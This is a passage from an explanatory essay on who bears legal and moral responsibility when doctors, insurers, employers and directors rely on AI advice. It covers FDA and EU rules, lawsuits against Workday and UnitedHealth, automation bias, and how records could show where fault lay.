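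A follow-up experiment varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. In the case, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the AI flagged a brain bleed in a patient with a suspected stroke, but the radiologist considered the scan normal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage. An abstract that seems to describe the same study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives 282 participants. Participants sided with the patient less often when told that the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than when told that the radiologist had read it only once, after the AI flagged it.

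Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents this as a finding about how AI fits into a radiologist's work. The finding is attractive to a hospital's lawyers, but the double read didn't help the patient in the story, and it isn't clear that judging first prevents errors. A hospital could adopt double reading, use more of its radiologists' time and win more lawsuits without missing fewer bleeds. Jurors' opinions can't show whether a second look helps patients, though it may well help some.

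Participants in both studies judged written summaries, whereas real jurors hear experts on both sides, see the injured person, and have to agree on a verdict together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers' guesses about what a jury would do affect settlements.

### Which tools does the FDA regulate?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

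- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that these conditions have not changed, but the FDA's interpretation of them has. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026 that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating what information the software needs, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing the professional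 what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

Software that gives one specific answer instead of options fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, pairs examples of software covered by this policy with similar products that the agency would regulate.

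| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, naming only one if the others are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
| Predicts future heart problems | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
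| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |

The invented emergency tool would probably be a device if its developer sold it for deciding urgent cases of chest pain. The FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice when they make critical, time-sensitive decisions, so software intended for such decisions fails the fourth condition. Faruq and Deoras also classify software that detects stroke or sepsis and sounds an alarm as a device.

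But the exemption depends on the software's intended use. A tool intended for non-urgent literature searches can be exempt, and a doctor can still open it while a patient with chest pain waits. The students and resident at Mount Sinai consulted OpenEvidence within seconds of a patient's arrival. Unless the developer encouraged such use, a literature tool may stay exempt even when doctors use it in urgent situations, where the FDA expects people to rely on it too much.

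The maker of a tool that is exempt from device rules can still be sued, and may even have one fewer defence. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker, but the maker of an exempt tool has no such approval to cite.

### Can a doctor really review the advice independently?

The FDA's account of automation bias covers both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no alert. The agency says this understanding informs its reading of the fourth condition, and it focuses on how automated the software is and how little time the professional has.

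But time and an explanation to read may not be enough. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, most doctors who thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own correct one. Those doctors had been able to review the basis for the recommendation, and the review may have helped persuade them.

A language model's explanation is also an uncertain basis for review, because even a good explanation won't show that the model never requested the decisive test. The FDA's advice to show missing data addresses this problem better than its advice to describe the algorithm. But showing missing data works only if the software detects what is missing, and the models in OncoRounds often didn't.

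The 2026 policy on single answers also depends on calibration. It allows a tool to name only one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If a model states 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time, the alternatives have a combined chance of 15% rather than 5%. An overconfident tool will therefore leave out diagnoses that a doctor ought to see. According to Mondaq's *Developers take note FDA issues clinical decision support software final guidance*, the FDA's 2022 guidance warned that a single output could cause automation bias where a list of options might not. The 2026 policy allows more of that risk in return for simpler advice.

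Under the guidance, developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that professionals can review the advice. A demanding test would include realistic errors and measure how many of them doctors find. A test that asked doctors whether they understood the explanation would be much easier to pass and would reveal little about automation bias.

### The same patient in the European Union

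The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update can make an older product count as new.

If the woman with the clot lived in the EU and the tool fell under the new rules, she would have to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once she shows that it is likely. The developer may then try to disprove what the court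 has presumed.

The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. If a defect in the tool and the doctor's negligence together caused the harm, she can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital under national law. The court would still consider an instruction to verify every answer when deciding whether the tool was defective, but a contract term can't exclude the developer's liability.

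It is less clear whether one wrong answer from a language model is a defect. Under the directive's recitals, information as such is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper with dangerously wrong health advice was not a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong diagnosis is also just information. That argument seems weak for a tool sold to produce diagnoses, because that is its function, but courts will have to settle it.

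The directive doesn't cover negligence by the doctor or hospital, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in using or supplying an AI system led to a harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act specifically requires that those people can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties:

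| Use | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and other employment decisions, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU product-safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The August date matters for the hypothetical tool if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, as most diagnostic software is. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on his own initiative may not be a medical device, because its developer did not intend it for diagnosis.

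The EU AI Act doesn't give an injured patient a claim for damages. From August 2028 it could help her bring one under the Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Until then, she would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

### Can directors rely on AI advice?

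A bad business decision is not in itself unlawful. Suppose a board approves a new factory because a model put its chance of meeting its targets at 80%, and the factory fails. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the failure alone would not make the directors liable. Courts there generally don't second-guess directors who were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest.

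Directors can lose this protection if they decide without informing themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting, based mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation. A board that approved a factory based on a chatbot's one-page answer would risk the same criticism. Delaware later let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many have done so, but the exemption doesn't cover bad faith.

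Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The law refers to people, so a board probably can't treat a language model as one of these experts. A board is safer having a finance director or consultant examine the model's forecast and sign the report. That person would need to check the assumptions, because a signature alone doesn't make the forecast more reliable.

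Companies generally can't avoid responsibility to outsiders by blaming the software either. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company, alleging that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A disparate-impact claim concerns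 a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

Workday's main defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the plaintiffs' theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated rejecting or advancing candidates to it. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over proceed together on a preliminary basis, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage was low.

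Two rulings in 2026 strengthened the plaintiffs' position. On 6 March the judge held that the federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, including those of people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California. Under the ruling, an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. The judge also dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs raised it too late.

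In September the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class. A later episode of *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that, in their statistics, rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from what one would expect without a disparity, and rejections of women more than 15.

These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't show how large the disparities are. Suppose two groups of a million applicants each have rejection rates of 80% and 81%. The difference is only one percentage point, yet it is about 18 standard errors:

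$$\frac{0.81 - 0.80}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1{,}000{,}000}}} \approx 18$$

With a few thousand applicants, the same statistic would mean a very large gap. The court will need to know the actual rates and whether the groups applied for similar jobs with similar qualifications. The plaintiffs also argue that no person reviewed the applications, because rejections arrived very quickly, often at night or at weekends. The timing is some evidence of this, but an employer could also schedule messages about decisions that people had made earlier.

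*Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show the tools treated them all in the same way. If Workday succeeds, most applicants would have to sue alone, which the plaintiffs call unrealistic given the cost (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

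Employers can face discrimination claims over the same rejections for which plaintiffs sued the vendor, and some of these claims depend on entirely different evidence. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions in which employers' defences did not depend on whether they had used AI. In the EU, a decision can fall under the rules on automated decisions even when a person is involved. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender relies heavily on it.

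### UnitedHealth and the cost of overruling an algorithm

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued UnitedHealth in 2023, blaming a tool called nH Predict, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the patient will need. The company has said it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions.

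The complaint alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. News reports often say that the tool has a 90% error rate, but nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the overall error rate is lower than 90%, perhaps much lower.

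The tool's contribution is also uncertain. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a federal investigation that found insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials handled by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict. But insurers reversed about 95% of appealed denials for skilled-nursing stays in general, so appeals succeeded nearly as often without a naviHealth review. The insurers' readiness to deny this kind of care may explain the reversed denials more than the algorithm does.

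Internal documents are better evidence of a problem with human oversight. They show that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of Lokken's 19 days is less than five hours. Even if the company applied the target to averages, an employee who thought the prediction was wrong for a particular patient had a strong reason not to say so.

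In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. The insurance documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend on how much those people actually decided rather than on nH Predict's accuracy. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information, but the court has not ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke the contract.

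In a similar case, Cigna's doctors allegedly used an automated system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second. At that speed, a doctor can't have considered the individual patient. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent three million people.

### Will insurance pay?

An injured person often depends on an insurer for compensation, whoever a court holds responsible. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Insurers choose whether to add them, so two companies using the same AI tool may have very different coverage.

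A malpractice policy that covers a doctor's negligence may still cover a case in which the doctor consulted a language model, but doctors and hospitals need to check for AI exclusions and for conditions on which tools they may use. An exclusion poses the greatest risk to the woman with the clot if she sues a small developer, because a start-up without insurance may be unable to pay for a lifetime of care even if she wins.

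## Is it fair to hold the human reviewer responsible?

It is fair to blame a doctor or manager who skipped a check that they had time to make and that would probably have exposed the error. It is much less fair to blame them for every wrong answer they accept, because a tool that displays nearly the same confidence for wrong answers as for right ones gives them little help in deciding which to check. The developer that designed the display, and the hospital or company that chose the tool and set the workload, can often prevent such errors more easily than the reviewer can. These are judgments about moral blame, which does not always coincide with legal liability.

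### Could the reviewer have acted differently?

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition is that the person had enough control over the action. On one standard view, described in the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, this means they could have done otherwise. The epistemic (knowledge) condition is that they understood well enough what they were doing and what might follow. For a doctor who accepts bad advice, the questions are whether they could have rejected it and whether they could have known it was wrong.

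In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) apply the two conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, using 48 features of the patient's electronic record. The record can't capture everything about a patient's fluid balance, so the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor who gave the fluid anyway would meet both conditions. But if a dose is wrong because the model learned a misleading pattern from earlier patients, the doctor may find no sign of the error at the bedside.

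Habli and colleagues conclude that clinicians have enough control and understanding to be responsible for their final choice. But they argue that delegating part of the decision weakens both conditions, since doctors neither control nor fully understand how the system reaches its recommendation. Taken alone, that argument would also weaken doctors' responsibility for acting on a potassium result, because they don't control how the laboratory machine measures potassium and few could explain it in detail. Yet they are responsible for acting on it. The difference is that they know roughly how often the machine is wrong and when to repeat the test, while a doctor using a language model often doesn't know how often it is wrong or when to check its answer.

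Habli and colleagues also describe a dilemma. If doctors work out their own answer every time, the tool adds little, and if they don't, they accept its advice blindly. In practice, doctors can check some cases and not others. Suppose a doctor sees 24 patients in an eight-hour shift and an independent check takes ten minutes. Checking everyone would take four hours, but checking the six patients who might have something fatal would take one. A hospital can fairly expect those six checks if it schedules the hour, but otherwise it has taken away part of the doctor's control. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, points out that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

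### Could the reviewer have known?

Any doctor can know that these tools make mistakes, but it is harder to tell which answers are wrong. In the earlier 100-answer example, the model was wrong 20% of the time overall and 15% of the time when it stated 95% confidence, so a doctor who sees "95%" has only slightly more reason to trust the answer than one who sees no number. A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complains that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

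Doctors also misjudge how reliable a tool is overall. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an exercise meant to adjust doctors' trust in an AI system's lists of diagnoses. The exercise didn't make the doctors more accurate, and they overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%.

The Pakistani trial of planted errors gives some support to both sides. Trained doctors followed wrong advice, so following it isn't a sign of unusual carelessness. But they probably put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, so evidently many doctors could get these cases right. Some of them, however, hadn't read the advice.

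Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John had failed to read a warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for not knowing what it did. Philosophers call the earlier failure a "benighting act". A doctor's benighting act might be skipping the examination that would have revealed a swollen calf, or ignoring a notice that the tool tends to miss blood clots. If the hospital knew about the missed clots and sent no notice, the doctor's ignorance is the hospital's fault.

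Philosophers disagree about how much John had to realise at the time to be blameworthy. Some would blame him only if he knew he was wrong to ignore the sign, which would excuse most people who never thought about it. Others think it is enough that he could reasonably have foreseen the danger. The second view seems better for licensed professionals, because a licence certifies, in part, that they can foresee such dangers.

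### How blame reaches the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who had limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the warning came back. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them.

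Elish argues that certification made it easier to blame the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. An instruction to verify every answer could similarly shift blame from the developer of a medical tool to the human reviewer.

A few chosen accidents can't show how often the wrong person is blamed, and Elish describes one counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because months of investigation came before the news coverage. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the fault, so people can apparently take the knowledge condition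 into account when they assign blame, once the facts are clear.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply Elish's idea to medicine. They fear that clinicians will absorb unwanted liability as a heat sink absorbs a machine's unwanted heat. They compare the clinician to the driver of a Tesla whose Autopilot gives up control less than a second before a collision. The comparison is too strong for most clinical work, where a doctor has at least a few minutes to decide. More usefully, they propose that a tool could predict how each treatment would affect a diabetes patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to choose, instead of recommending insulin. That would give the doctor a real decision again, although an overconfident prediction could mislead them just as an overconfident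 recommendation does.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, funded the work by Lawton and colleagues. Lawton's declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink". According to Mondaq, the society also wants the law changed because clinicians risk blame both for rejecting good advice and for following bad advice. The society has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

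Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that hospitals now expect superhuman judgement from doctors, who must avoid errors by relying on AI and also know when to override it (summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). They cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable for bad outcomes than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology trial, doctors using CORA were right 82.6% of the time. A doctor who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the tool's would have been right 94% of the time. Judging doctors by outcomes alone holds them to that 94%, a demanding standard. A JAMA essay reported in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) suggests that in at least some parts of medicine, AI alone may come to do better than physicians who use it. Where that is true, rarely overruling the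 tool is a sensible policy, even though some of the resulting errors will look inexcusable afterwards.

The law requires reasonable care, not perfect judgement, so the demand for superhuman judgement must come mainly from hospitals and the public. The claim that this demand leads to burnout and further mistakes is less certain. Patil says in Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI* that she and her colleagues are extrapolating from research that isn't specific to doctors.

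### Why the reviewer shouldn't be excused altogether

The doctor is often the only person involved who has met the patient. Unlike the developer, the doctor can press the patient's calf, ask about a recent flight, and notice that the patient looks far sicker than the typed summary suggests.

Many doctors accept the responsibility that comes with their licence. The German trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed considered it inseparable from their role, with or without AI, though some acknowledged that an AI recommendation could subtly change their sense of responsibility. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* says that if a psychiatrist simply trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, it is still the psychiatrist's fault.

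Responsibility also depends on who chose the tool. A doctor who opens a chatbot on their own phone should answer for that choice. But Patil points out that doctors have no control over the systems their hospital buys, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using a tool that would have prevented a misdiagnosis.

Excusing reviewers could make them careless. One physician in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* says, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore." *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists the intention to do the job properly among its conditions for effective oversight, and a hospital can't supply that intention for a doctor. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and immediate feedback made people reject wrong advice more often, but they still accepted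 more than half of it. Fear of blame may therefore improve checking, but it is unlikely to be enough.

The design of a tool can affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered them all six possible actions, or just four, two or one of them, and they could also reject every action. People with one option felt less responsible and decided faster than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

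Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers need a meaningful choice. But people with several options felt more responsible even after the last emergency, in which every available action crashed the drone. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes, which were avoidable and more common in their groups. Still, feeling responsible is poor evidence of having had control. A hospital could make doctors feel responsible by giving them choices that make no difference, a danger Faas and colleagues also warn about.

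### Sharing responsibility

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that developers who aim to influence clinicians' decisions take on a duty of care to patients similar to the clinicians' own. The argument is particularly convincing for undisclosed miscalibration, because the developer can test the tool before release and change what it displays. If developers were liable only for miscalibration they knew about, they would have a reason not to test. The duty should therefore be to measure calibration and publish the result, with a description of the patients it was measured on. It would also have to cover wording, or a developer could remove the 95% and have the tool simply state that the patient has a strained muscle.

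Published figures may not hold for a hospital's own patients, so the hospital should test the tool too. When the tool gives answers at 95% confidence, 100 confirmed cases are usually enough to show that its accuracy falls ten percentage points short. Detecting a three-point shortfall would take about 330, so small clinics would have to pool their results. Local testing also adds to a long list of duties. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI in the NHS, 20 of them legally necessary.

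Under strict liability, the developer or hospital would pay for harm from wrong advice even if it had been careful, so the patient wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew. But a tool can cause some errors while preventing more. In the earlier invented example, the tool reduced doctors' errors from 25 to 18 per 100 cases, but in 12 of the 18 the doctor had followed wrong advice. A developer liable for all 12 would pay heavily even though its tool made patients safer, and in about three of the 12 the doctor would have been wrong without the tool. The developer could raise the tool's price to cover the claims, but some hospitals would then go without it.

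Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to share the risk through an insurance pool. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. Such a fund can pay patients sooner than a lawsuit but weakens the incentive to prevent errors unless members with worse records pay more. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue that legal responsibility should be settled before healthcare organisations adopt AI. One practical reason is that clinicians in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were less willing to rely on AI advice because they were unsure who would be accountable.

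The best combination seems to be a compensation fund and enforceable testing duties for developers and hospitals. Doctors would still answer to their licensing body for skipping a check they had time to make.

### Which records would show where the fault lay?

Investigators completed their report on Flight 447 after searchers found its flight recorders in 2011. An investigator would need a similar record to reconstruct a decision made with AI.

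| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an untested update caused the error |
| Input the model received | Whether it had the decisive facts |
| Answer and stated confidence, as displayed | Whether the display was misleading |
| The person's judgement before the advice | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| Time available and time spent | Whether a check was possible |
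| Reason for accepting or rejecting the advice | What the person noticed or overlooked |

The version alone isn't enough, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run and the supplier may withdraw old versions.

Suppose the records for the woman whose blood clot the doctor missed show that the supplier updated the model three weeks earlier and the hospital didn't retest it. A nurse had noted a swollen calf, but the hospital's software never passed the note to the model. The doctor first wrote "possible clot", then read the advice for 40 seconds with 11 patients waiting, and accepted it because "the tool was very confident". Most of the fault is the hospital's, for the missing note, the skipped retest and the workload. The developer shares the blame if its own tests had shown that the 95% was too high. The doctor is also partly to blame, because they already suspected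 a clot and could have checked with a blood test. If the doctor had first suspected a strained muscle, the tool would have failed to correct a mistake instead of causing one.

Suppose a buyer for a clothing retailer orders 10,000 winter coats because a model gives a 90% chance of selling at least 9,000. The shops sell 5,000. The buyer had estimated 6,000, and the model's input left out the closure of 12 shops. The buyer spent three minutes on the forecast and noted that any order more than 10% below the model's recommendation needs a director's approval. The company's rule and the missing data explain most of the error, much as naviHealth's target discouraged staff from departing from its algorithm. If the buyer knew about the closures, they should have asked for approval anyway.

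The failed forecast doesn't by itself show that the model was overconfident, since one in ten forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail. An investigator would also need the records of the company's other forecasts to judge whether it was.

Software can store the version, input, answer and times automatically, but reviewers have to record their first judgement and their reason themselves. If this takes a minute per patient, a doctor who sees 24 patients in a shift would spend 24 minutes on it. A hospital could require these two entries only for high-risk cases and a random sample of the rest. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends that institutions provide templates for such checks instead of leaving doctors to improvise.

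These records would also let employers watch their staff closely. A ten-second review may be careless, or an experienced doctor may have seen the answer at once. If managers rank doctors by review time, doctors will leave the screen open after they have finished. People who expect a court to read their reasons will write something safe, such as "considered all alternatives", which is useless to an investigator. Hospitals could reduce these problems by opening individual records only after an incident and keeping them out of routine appraisals. But a hospital that alone controls the records can also hide its own failures, so injured patients and independent investigators need a right to see them.
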